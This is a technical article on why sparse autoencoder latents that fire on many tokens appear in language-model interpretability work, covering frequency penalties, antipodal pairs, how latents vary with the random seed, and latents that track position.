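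Raising a latent's threshold would be a simpler way to make it fire less often, but it may not be enough. For example, if a signal's strength on each token is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $10\sqrt{\lambda}$, an ideal latent for it fires on 90% of tokens under the L0 penalty. The quadratic-frequency penalty with $\nu_0 = 0.1$ raises the best threshold to $3.7\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the latent still fires on 63% of tokens. Ten latents that divide the signal cleanly would each fire on only 8.4% of tokens, and the total loss due to the signal would fall from $6.3\lambda$ to $1.7\lambda$. None of the ten would count as dense, although together they would fire on 84% of tokens.

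Real latents could divide the tokens among themselves only if their encoders could distinguish them by some property. For example, a latent for late positions in the context might split into one for late positions in legal text and another for late positions in recipes. An explanation of the first that mentioned only legal text could score well while omitting position, the property the language model was tracking.

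The commenter on the post who suggested that frequent latents might be the axes of a common multidimensional feature made much the same objection. If they are, splitting them could move the autoencoder further from the model's own features even as its scores improved. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc and asked why the spread of frequencies should matter. The usual sparsity loss at least relates to minimizing description length.

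The bit counts in the previous section support that last point. Each firing of a latent active on 30% of tokens takes 9.9 bits to transmit, compared with 16.1 for a latent active on 0.5%, but the quadratic-frequency penalty per firing is nearly four times as large. Splitting the 30% latent into ten latents at 3% would reduce the penalty but lengthen the description from 2.98 to 4.04 bits per token, if the sender encodes each latent separately.

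The authors conceded most of this. They thought it plausible that something pathological was happening, said they would probably have checked more if they had been continuing with autoencoder research, and presented the method as a proof of concept. They partly disagreed with the criticism that the method was ad hoc. Machine learning has a long record of improvised training procedures that work surprisingly well, and they considered such procedures acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted that principle but doubted that auto-interpretability scores measure what people care about. That seems to be the real disagreement, and the scoring problem described above partly supports the reader's doubt.

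They had not tested the new autoencoders on practical tasks, such as steering a model or detecting a property of its input, and they had not combined the penalty with other training improvements. They suspected that a better loss would have to separate pathological latents from legitimate ones, which firing frequency alone cannot do.

To tell removal from splitting, one could train two autoencoders on the same activations with the same width and L0, one with the frequency penalty and one without. For each dense latent in the standard autoencoder, the next step is to look in the other for latents with nearly the same decoder direction and compare the tokens on which they fire. The possible outcomes would look different:

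| What became of the dense latent | Reconstruction along its direction | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training dropped its signal | Worse at all strengths | Little or nothing |
| Its threshold rose | Worse mainly where the signal is weak | One latent with the same direction, firing on the tokens where the signal is strongest |
| It split | About as good | Several nearly parallel latents that together fire on most of the same tokens |
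| It was a mixture, and its parts now have latents of their own | About as good | Several latents with different directions, each with its own explanation |

The small loss in reconstruction is some evidence against the first outcome, unless the frequent latents contributed little to begin with. We cannot use it to distinguish between the other three.

A multidimensional feature that has been split into several latents could look like a separated mixture, because its axes are not parallel. To distinguish the two, one would have to check whether the replacement latents all stay within the dense subspace of the standard autoencoder. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, also reports that individual frequent latents change with the random seed, although the subspace they span is robust to it. A comparison therefore needs two standard autoencoders with different seeds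 as a control, to show how many latents fail to match without any penalty.

Matching directions would still not show that the replacements have the same effect on the language model. One could test this by deleting all the replacements from the reconstruction and checking whether the model's predictions change as they do when the original latent is deleted. Smith and colleagues report no such test. Sun and colleagues studied a related question by retraining an autoencoder on activations with the dense subspace removed.

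### Binary latents and where the information goes

Frequent latents can also appear when training removes something else. Many latents have a clear meaning when they fire strongly and an obscure one when they fire weakly. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe one that fires inside Python documentation strings over the top seven tenths of its activation range and in all sorts of other text below that. To get rid of such weak activations, they forced every latent to be either 0 or 1:

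$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarize}\left[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\right]+b_{\text{dec}}$$

A latent that fires now always adds the same vector, and its strength can no longer carry information.

Quirke and colleagues used skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, for most of their experiments. A transcoder has the architecture of a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer component's output from that component's input instead of reconstructing the input. The "skip" is an extra linear map from input to output that bypasses the latents. They trained binary and continuous versions with several values of $k$ and three random seeds each.

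The scoring used 100 latents sampled from each of four layers. A language model explained each latent from 40 excerpts and used the explanation to classify 50 excerpts on which the latent fired and 50 on which it did not. The binary versions matched or beat the continuous ones on the plain average score in every layer and at every $k$, but they often did worse when the average was weighted by firing frequency.

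In layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on over half of 10 million tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10%. The very frequent binary latents tended to have low scores, and the excerpts for one of them showed no recognizable pattern. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these latents. They conclude that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate, though they say they cannot prove it.

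The experiment shows that making most latents easier to explain can produce a few that are very hard to explain. It is weaker evidence that those few are polysemantic. A transcoder with continuous latents can represent the overall size of its output by scaling them all together, without a separate latent. Binary latents can't be scaled, so a binary transcoder may need extra latents for a quantity like this, which is relevant on nearly every token. Those latents would fire constantly and look meaningless in excerpts, yet each could have one simple function. Plotting their activity against output size would be an easy check, but the paper does not report one.

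The skip connection may also partly explain the absence of frequent continuous latents, because it can pass a signal linearly from input to output without using any of the $k$ active latents. But the binary version had the same connection, so this cannot explain the difference between the two.

The result may not hold for larger models. In a single run on SmolLM2-1.7B, binary transcoders scored higher even after weighting, at 0.80 compared with 0.66 when scored on highlighted tokens and 0.70 compared with 0.67 when scored on whole excerpts. Binary latents also reconstruct less accurately and worsen the language model's predictions more when they replace the original component. Quirke and colleagues do not recommend them for most purposes.

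### The frequency penalty in Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified version of the frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues had tried on Gemma 2 in their exploratory post. It describes a collection of autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection on December 19.

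The main sparsity term in Gemma Scope 2 is a "quadratic L0 penalty", a confusingly similar name for a different thing. It is proportional to

$$\left(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^{*}\right)^2$$

where $L_0^{*}$ is the desired number of active latents. The square applies to the number of latents active on one token, not to the frequency of one latent across tokens. Both dictionaries in the example of 1,000 latents could have exactly 20 active latents on every token, and with a target of 20 this penalty would be zero for both. It holds L0 near its target and leaves the spread of frequencies as free as before. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a secondary penalty aimed specifically at high-frequency latents.

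The developers report that the addition prevented such latents from forming. This agrees with the Gemma 2 histograms and extends the result to a much larger set of models. It does not show whether the signal disappeared or moved into rarer latents.

The release also does not isolate the penalty's effect on interpretability, because training changed in other ways at the same time. One change was a Matryoshka loss, which requires progressively larger portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own. This loss probably counteracts the frequency penalty somewhat, since a small set of latents reconstructs best if each is active on a lot of text.

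The choice of autoencoder collection now matters a great deal for research on dense latents. Sun and colleagues found most of theirs in the original Gemma Scope, which Google trained without a frequency penalty. Finding hardly any latents active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma Scope 2 would reflect how Google trained those autoencoders, and would not show that Gemma 3 lacks features that are active on most tokens.

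## Whether frequent latents reflect the model or the autoencoder

A frequency penalty gets rid of most dense latents, so their number depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. The directions they cover could still come from the language model. Sun and colleagues tested this by studying the geometry of dense latents, and by removing the directions those latents cover and retraining the autoencoder. Other researchers have compared autoencoders that start from different random weights. The results suggest that the language model largely determines the space that dense latents cover, while the autoencoder's training determines which directions in that space become individual latents.

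### Antipodal pairs

A signal that can be positive or negative along a direction needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. If their activations are $f_1$ and $f_2$ and their decoder directions are $d$ and $-d$, they add $(f_1 - f_2)\,d$ to the reconstruction, and this term can point either way.

Because of the decoder bias, an autoencoder can need two latents to represent even a quantity that is never negative. Suppose a model stores each token's distance from the start of a 1,024-token context along one direction. The bias can supply the average distance, about 512, on every token. One latent adds to that average on late tokens, and the other subtracts from it on early ones, so each can fire on up to about half of all tokens. A rare concept is absent from most tokens, so the best bias for it is close to zero and one latent is enough.

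The autoencoder could instead set the bias at the low end of the range and use one latent that fires on nearly every token, but a pair of latents has a slightly lower loss. In an example from the previous section, a signal was equally likely to have any strength between 0 and $10\sqrt{\lambda}$, and a single latent for it fired on 90% of tokens. If the bias is in the middle of the range, each latent of a pair fires on 40% of tokens, and the total loss due to the signal falls from $0.93\lambda$ to $0.87\lambda$. The loss falls further if most tokens are near the middle, where neither latent fires. So the line may come from the model even though its division into two dense latents comes from the autoencoder.

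Sun and colleagues measure how close a latent comes to having an exact opposite with an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. If another latent is nearly opposite in both, the two cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Near-duplicates would also score close to 1, because both cosines would be close to +1. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines approached −1. A score above 0.9 means both pairs of directions are within 26 degrees of being exactly opposite.

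The score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 and in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, so it does not depend on one model or design. The trend may not extend to transcoders, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe dense transcoder features that don't form such pairs.

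The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token. This follows mostly from the geometry, so it adds little evidence that they track one quantity. If two encoder directions are exactly opposite and equally long, the two pre-activations always add up to the sum of the latents' encoder biases, so both latents can fire only if that sum is positive.

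A pair could also represent two unrelated features that share a dimension, rather than one signed quantity. Elhage and colleagues found such sharing in toy networks, but it suits rare features better than latents that each fire on 30% of tokens.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

The most direct experiment removes the dense subspace from the activations and checks whether dense latents come back. Sun and colleagues began with TopK autoencoders for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, which they trained on a billion tokens of web text. They took the decoder directions of all the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and deleted the subspace these directions span from every activation. If $P$ is the matrix that projects a vector onto this subspace, the edited activations are

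$$x' = x - Px$$

They then trained a new autoencoder on $x'$. As a control, they chose an equal number of non-dense latents, deleted the subspace of those latents from the original activations, and trained a third autoencoder. They ran the whole procedure with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

At both sizes, the autoencoder without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. Sun and colleagues say that virtually none returned, and the abstract of the workshop paper says that no new ones appeared.

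TopK keeps the mean firing frequency fixed, so other latents had to take over the firings that had belonged to dense latents. These firings spread across rarer latents, though they could have pushed other latents above 10%.

A similar experiment on very rare latents in 2023 had the opposite result to the one on dense latents. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that about 60% of an autoencoder's latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and that nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. Another autoencoder, trained to be orthogonal to that direction, formed a new cluster of very rare latents along a different one, so such a cluster looks like a product of the autoencoder's training.

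Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number settled within about the first 100,000 steps, which they take as evidence that dense latents are not late-stage optimization noise. That seems right, but a stable count is little evidence against other kinds of artifact, since a latent that existed only because of the loss function could be just as persistent.

The retraining experiment covers only the last layer. Indirect evidence for the other layers comes from the angles between dense subspaces, which are 0 degrees when two subspaces coincide and 90 degrees when they are perpendicular. Sun and colleagues used latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens and found that layers 0–4 of Gemma 2 2B share one dense subspace and layers 10–22 share another. Google trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the overlap suggests that the model carries the same dense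 signals from layer to layer.

The overlap is less conclusive than it looks. The baseline was 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents per layer, whose subspaces were nearly perpendicular, but two independent random samples of 100 latents would have little in common even if they came from the same dictionary. The autoencoders also were not initialized independently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google DeepMind initialized every autoencoder in Gemma Scope with the same random seed.

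### A mixture could disappear in the same way

The retraining experiment links dense latents to something in the activations, but it does not show that each latent, or even the subspace, has a clear meaning. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes dense features as several features that the autoencoder has failed to separate, and such a feature could pass the same test.

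Suppose 60 rare features each have a direction of the form

$$g_i = c\,u + r_i$$

where $u$ is a component they all share and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other. If each feature occurs independently on 0.5% of tokens, a latent along $u$ that fires for all of them fires on 26% of tokens. Deleting $u$ leaves only the $r_i$, and no single direction is useful for all 60. The retrained autoencoder could represent each with its own rare latent, and no dense latent would return. A single frequent feature along $u$ would give the same result.

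The two cases may not be fully distinct. If the 60 features all represented nouns, $u$ might be how the model represents "noun", and the latent would then have one meaning. That depends on whether later layers use $u$ separately from the $r_i$, which we cannot learn by deleting $u$ from an autoencoder's training data.

The control is also limited because it matches the number of latents but not the variance they account for. One measure of a latent's contribution is its energy, the mean of its squared activation over all tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use energy to weight latents when comparing autoencoders in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* If two latents are equally strong when active, one that fires on 30% of tokens has 60 times the energy of one that fires on 0.5%. Deleting 100 such dense latents would remove about as much energy as deleting 6,000 of the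 rarer ones. Sun and colleagues describe the control set only as equally sized.

This matters because dense latents seem to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reports that they align with principal directions of variance. Sun and colleagues later found, however, that a single pair of latents accounts for most of the alignment with the first of these directions, and that the other dense latents barely align with the top few. Strong variation on most tokens is enough for an autoencoder to benefit from a frequent latent. The control shows that deleting arbitrary latents does not prevent dense ones from forming, but deleting any subspace with enough variance might.

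The mismatch is reversed when measured in dimensions. A hundred dense latents in 50 antipodal pairs span about 50 dimensions, while a hundred ordinary latents can span 100. The control may therefore have removed more dimensions than the main experiment, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the amount of space removed.

A better comparison would replace the deleted part of each activation with random noise that matches its variance in every direction, then retrain the autoencoder. If a similar number of dense latents came back, variance alone would be enough to produce them. If few came back, the original ones would have to depend on something about how the model uses the subspace, such as a signal that takes only a few distinct values.

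Some dense latents may also exist because of the autoencoder's bias. The workshop paper on high-frequency latents found that they are unusually similar to the bias vector, and Sun and colleagues found a group of such latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. The decoder bias adds the same vector on every token, so a latent parallel to it can only lengthen or shorten that vector. Activations presumably differ in how much of this common component they contain, but the latent might only be correcting a constant that is too large on some tokens and too small on others.

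### The subspace recurs across seeds

If an autoencoder's latents correspond to features of the model, training it again from different random weights should give the same latents. In the workshop paper on high-frequency latents, retraining gave the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. The recurring subspace supports the conclusion of the retraining experiment, since random initialization would be unlikely to produce the same subspace each time by chance. Researchers who interpret dense latents one by one, however, may be studying directions that would not appear in another run.

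Latents that are not dense also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They matched latents one-to-one across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents met this standard. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in no other run.

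Their results for frequency only partly agree with those for dense latents. The most frequent latents tended to appear in all nine autoencoders, and the rarest in only one. Yet many unshared latents fired more often than the average shared one, and over the whole dictionary, better-matched latents seemed to fire less often. The differences could come from the activations, since the residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers and so may have more signals that are present on every token than the output of one feedforward layer does. In any case, an overall match rate would not settle the question for dense latents, because they are such a small share of the dictionary. A comparison weighted by energy, like that of Suvorikova and colleagues, would give them much more influence.

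Whether a latent seems to recur across runs also depends on how researchers match latents. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity of decoder directions and similarity of activations can be independent. Two latents can have the same decoder direction without ever firing together, or perpendicular decoder directions while firing in exact proportion. A dense latent with no match by decoder direction in a second run might therefore still have a counterpart there that fires on the same tokens.

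The most detailed study of seed dependence is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026). The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in that run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

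The unstable latents, which rarely reappeared, lay in a somewhat smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that subspace recurred across runs. Its main directions in one run accounted for the unstable latents of another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. The workshop paper found the same pattern for dense latents, but the unstable latents here were not dense. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction. Their subspace was also large, with an effective size of about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so it is not very surprising that it covered most of the unstable latents from other runs.

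A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives clearer evidence of how this pattern could arise. They generated 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features from a known set of 100. Of these features, 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the plane itself recurred more reliably than chance would predict. Individual features can therefore exist in the data but be impossible to recover consistently if too many of them share too few dimensions.

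More training may make latents more stable, but probably only to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of unstable latents leveled off at about 8%. Like the early plateau in the number of dense latents, this plateau can hide differences in which latents each run contains.

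Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automated explanations could still score well. This control would be useful for dense latents too, but Sun and colleagues do not report a similar test. If a random model had just as many dense latents, they could reflect the text and the architecture rather than anything the model had learned.

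### Why sparsity says less about the axes of frequent features

Dense latents may be unstable because training pushes only weakly toward the model's own directions when features often occur together. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents co-occur extremely often and that linear combinations of the true features also work for reconstruction. The dense latents might therefore span the right space without lining up with the features in it.

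Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each is present on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of the other. Their strengths, $a$ and $b$, are each positive when the corresponding feature is present and zero otherwise. With one latent per feature, the two latents contribute $2p$ to L0.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

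The second coordinate can be negative, so it needs an antipodal pair. When either feature is present, both coordinates are nonzero (unless $a$ and $b$ are exactly equal), so two latents fire. At least one feature is present on a share $2p - p^2$ of tokens, which gives

$$\frac{L_0^{\text{rotated}}}{L_0^{\text{true}}} = \frac{2(2p-p^2)}{2p} = 2-p$$

The rotated latents reconstruct the activations just as well, so only sparsity favors the true axes. The table shows by how much.

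| Frequency of each feature | L0 with true axes | L0 with rotated axes | Ratio | Extra firings per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.90 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.10 | 0.18 |

Using the wrong axes nearly doubles the number of firings for rare features but adds only a tenth for features that are almost always present. For features present on every token, L0 is the same with either set of axes. In relative terms, sparsity therefore distinguishes the true axes from wrong ones less clearly as features become more frequent.

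The last column complicates the argument, because the penalty in the loss depends on the number of extra firings, which is $2p(1-p)$ per token and peaks at a frequency of 50%. An L0 penalty therefore pushes toward the true axes more strongly overall for two independent features at 30% than for two at 1%. So frequency alone does not explain why dense latents with frequencies of 10% to 50% would be unstable.

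Co-occurrence is a better explanation. If $q$ is the probability that one feature is present given that the other is, the ratio becomes $2 - q$ and the number of extra firings becomes $2p(1-q)$. Independent features have $q = p$. For two features that are each present on 30% of tokens, raising $q$ from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the ratio from 1.7 to 1.2 and the extra firings from 0.42 to 0.12 per token. Two rare features with the same $q$ would have the same ratio, so the problem is not limited to dense latents. It affects dense latents more because features that are present on most tokens must co-occur on some of them.

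Smaller rotations can increase the loss even less. If a latent is 10 degrees away from the true axis, it picks up the other feature at 17% of full strength. A threshold above that would keep the latent inactive when only the other feature is present, so L0 would not increase and the rotation would add only a small reconstruction error.

The calculation also shows how the wrong axes can make two clear features look like polysemy. At $p = 30\%$, the latent for the sum fires whenever either feature is present, which is on 51% of tokens. A reader of its excerpts would see two unrelated kinds of token and conclude that the latent mixed two meanings. The two latents for the difference would each fire on about 26% of tokens and form a perfect antipodal pair, even though neither feature ever takes a negative value. High antipodality scores therefore don't rule out misaligned axes.

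Existing experiments agree with parts of this account, though none tests it on dense latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising $k$ in a TopK autoencoder from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. We would expect this if a larger $k$ made it easier for the autoencoder to use axes that waste firings. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar but more general argument. Reordering or rescaling an autoencoder's latents doesn't change how it works, while rotating them normally changes which ones fire, but some freedom to rotate can remain within a group of latents that fire together. The paper predicts that initialization and regularization determine whether different runs agree on single directions within such a group, and matter less for whether they agree on the subspace.

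More data cannot determine which directions an autoencoder learns if different choices give the same minimum loss. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents under several conditions. One condition is that every optimal solution has the same directions, apart from their order. Two features present on every token would violate this condition under an L0 penalty.

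The older L1 penalty depends on activation strength, so it can be lower for one set of axes than another even when both have the same L0. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents were unstable in an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 62, compared with 10% in a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 64, although the L1 autoencoder reconstructed less accurately.

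Agreement between runs does not prove that the axes are right, however. Suppose the two independent features have nearly equal strength whenever they are present. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then multiplies the L1 penalty by

$$\frac{2-p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The L1 penalty for the rotated latents is 1.41 times the penalty for the true features when the features are active on 1% of tokens, and 1.20 times at 30%. Above about 59%, the rotated latents have the lower penalty, so every run could settle on the same wrong axes.

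Anthropic suggests that some dense features that are hard to interpret could each span part of a more interpretable subspace. If so, failing to explain one dense latent may reveal little about the subspace. Researchers can look for such subspaces by testing whether a combination of dense latents tracks a known property, even if no single latent does. Position is a natural property to test first, and Sun and colleagues already suspect that the latents they label as tracking sentences and paragraphs are mixtures of two related features.

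## Latents that track position

A language model can use position on every token, for example to predict from a sentence's length so far whether it is about to end. Length also helps predict paragraph breaks, and line breaks in text with a fixed line width.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, tested the line-break case on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict a line break, the model has to know how many characters have appeared since the last one. The researchers found a small subspace of the residual stream that holds this count. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, setting the activations in this one to zero had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. The researchers describe the subspace as densely active, so the model keeps the count up to date even on tokens where it hardly affects the prediction.

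Every token can carry a position signal without any one latent firing often. An autoencoder can divide the range of positions among many latents that each fire in a narrow band, or it can use one or two latents whose activation rises or falls across the whole range. The arrangement it learns depends partly on how the language model represents position.

### Learned and rotary position embeddings

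GPT-2 has a learned vector for every position and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) writes this as

$$e_t = E(x_t) + p_t$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the vector for the token at position $t$ and $p_t$ is the vector for the position. The residual stream therefore contains absolute position from the start, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct it.

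Most newer models, including Gemma 2, use rotary embeddings, which add no such vector. When a token attends to an earlier one, the model compares a query vector $q$ from the later token with a key vector $k$ from the earlier one. A rotary embedding first rotates each by an angle proportional to its position. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, the comparison gives

$$\langle R(m)\,q,\; R(n)\,k\rangle = q^{\top} R(n-m)\,k$$

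This depends on the distance between the tokens but not on where they are in the context. We might therefore expect an autoencoder for Gemma 2 to have no latents for absolute position.

Position gets into the residual stream even when no position embedding is added to it, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a transformer with neither the mask nor position embeddings could not take the order of its input into account. With the mask, each token can attend to one more token than the previous token could. For example, if an attention head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/100 at the hundredth. If the first token has a distinctive vector, the amount of that vector in the head's output indicates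 the position.

In this example the signal changes quickly at first and then hardly at all. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found a similar limitation in trained models with a causal mask and no position embeddings. These models could learn a preference for the beginning of a sequence but not for other locations. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias toward early positions but does not by itself act as a position embedding.

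In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention scores in three families of models with rotary embeddings (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). They predicted attention scores from the distance between two tokens, then added the tokens' absolute positions and checked how much the prediction improved. Absolute position explained an additional 25–31% of the variance for the first five tokens of a context, but less than 2% after the twenty-fifth token. Removing the causal mask eliminated most of the average effect.

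Deleting the single direction in the residual stream of a small Llama model that best predicted position reduced the effect of absolute position by only 3%, compared with 17% when 52 randomly chosen attention heads were switched off. So a direction can predict position well even if attention barely depends on it. This matters for position latents because researchers usually identify them by correlation alone.

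### Narrow bands in GPT-2's first layer

The simplest place to look for position latents is the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer, which is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. In 2024, two researchers spent a few days studying an autoencoder for this input, with 24,576 latents and trained on 128-token contexts. Because the input depends only on token and position, they could compute each latent's activation for every combination of the two without sampling text.

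They expected each latent's activation to have the form

$$f_i(\text{token}, t) = g_i(\text{token}) + h_i(t)$$

with one of the two terms always zero, so that every latent would respond to tokens or to positions but never to both. This turned out to be almost entirely true. To find the positional latents, they averaged each latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position and took the highest average as its score:

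$$p_i = \max_{t}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{token}}\; f_i(\text{token}, t)$$

A latent for one word scores close to zero because it doesn't activate on nearly all of the vocabulary. A latent that responded to half the vocabulary would score higher without tracking position, but the activations of the high-scoring latents varied little from token to token. About 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, had high scores.

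Each position-tracking latent fired in a limited range of positions. Its pre-activation roughly followed a sine wave along the context but rose above zero only once in the 128 positions, so the ReLU left a single bump. The first few positions had their own latents, while later positions shared latents with their neighbors. This makes sense because neighboring position vectors are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for nearly the same direction.

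Fifty latents can together cover every position without each being active often. If one is active at a time, each is active on an average of 2% of tokens, and that average would reach 10% only if five were active at a time. Most of these latents could therefore fall below the usual cut-off for dense latents, even though the position signal is present on every token.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a similar structure. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two of the ten are active at once, so on text with fixed-width lines each must be active about 20% of the time on average. If 100 latents divided the same range and two were active at once,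 each would be active 2% of the time on average. The number of latents that share a signal can therefore determine whether any of them is dense.

These bands would be a poor test case for polysemy, since each has an obvious meaning when plotted against position. But ten separate explanations would leave out that the counts lie along a curve in about six dimensions, where nearby counts have similar vectors. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents as approximate coordinates on this curve.

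### How context length changes the frequency

The first section gave an example of a latent whose frequency depends on context length. This effect differs between kinds of position latent. The table compares four hypothetical latents, assuming each keeps firing on the same positions when the context gets longer.

| Where the latent fires | 64-token contexts | 128-token contexts | 1,024-token contexts |
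|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fixed positions among the first 64 | 20.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| The first 45 tokens | 70.3% | 35.2% | 4.4% |
| Every token after the 77th | 0% | 39.8% | 92.5% |
| The first 5 tokens of each 20-token sentence | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |

A latent that fires at 13 fixed positions is just above the 10% threshold in 128-token contexts and far below it in 1,024-token contexts. A latent whose activation rises steadily along the context stays frequent at both lengths. One whose activation starts high and declines steadily becomes rare in long contexts, so two latents that describe the same quantity can differ in whether they pass the threshold. Context length barely affects a latent for position within a sentence, because its frequency depends on sentence length.

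The table applies to an existing autoencoder evaluated on longer text. Retraining on longer contexts could change all of these figures. If positions run to 1,024, the average position is later, and the autoencoder might adjust its bias and thresholds so that the early latent covers the first third of the longer range and is dense again.

Such an evaluation may not be possible for GPT-2. Beyond position 128, the first-layer autoencoder reconstructed activations worse than a random vector of similar length. Latents for early positions fired again at late ones, as though the context had started over. Latents for particular tokens also misfired. For example, one for arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep". Firing frequencies measured beyond that position are poor evidence about either the model or the training data. Autoencoders for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, do not seem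 to have this problem.

### Late and early latents deeper in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues trained several autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using different methods, and examined the densest latents in each. In every autoencoder, the two densest latents tracked position. One became more active toward the end of the context and fired on about 40% of tokens. The other became more active toward the beginning, except at the very first token, and fired on about 35%.

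The autoencoders used contexts of 64 tokens. If position alone determined when these latents fired, the first would fire on roughly the last 26 tokens and the second on about 22 near the beginning, and neither would fire on the 15 or so in the middle. This pattern is close to the earlier example of an antipodal pair, in which each latent fired on 40% of tokens. Gao and colleagues do not say whether these two latents have opposite decoder directions, though they report such opposite pairs for other very frequent latents, including the one for the first token.

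TopK probably affects both frequencies. Gao and colleagues think the latents would fire on more tokens if TopK did not discard their weak activations in favor of stronger ones from other latents. So 40% reflects the effective threshold, not a natural boundary in the model's representation of position.

The same two latents kept appearing, while the previous section found that individual dense latents change with the random seed. These findings may both hold, because Gao and colleagues compared the latents' behavior, not their directions. If the direction for position differs somewhat between runs, the latent can fail a strict cosine test even though its activation still clearly rises toward the end of every context. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to every token, which may make position a stronger and more consistent signal than other frequent features.

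The late latent may track how much information the model has accumulated rather than position itself. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, and they suggest this is because the residual stream contains more features there. Accumulated information and position are hard to separate in ordinary text because both increase toward the end. A long passage of repeated filler could separate them, because position would keep increasing while the text added little information.

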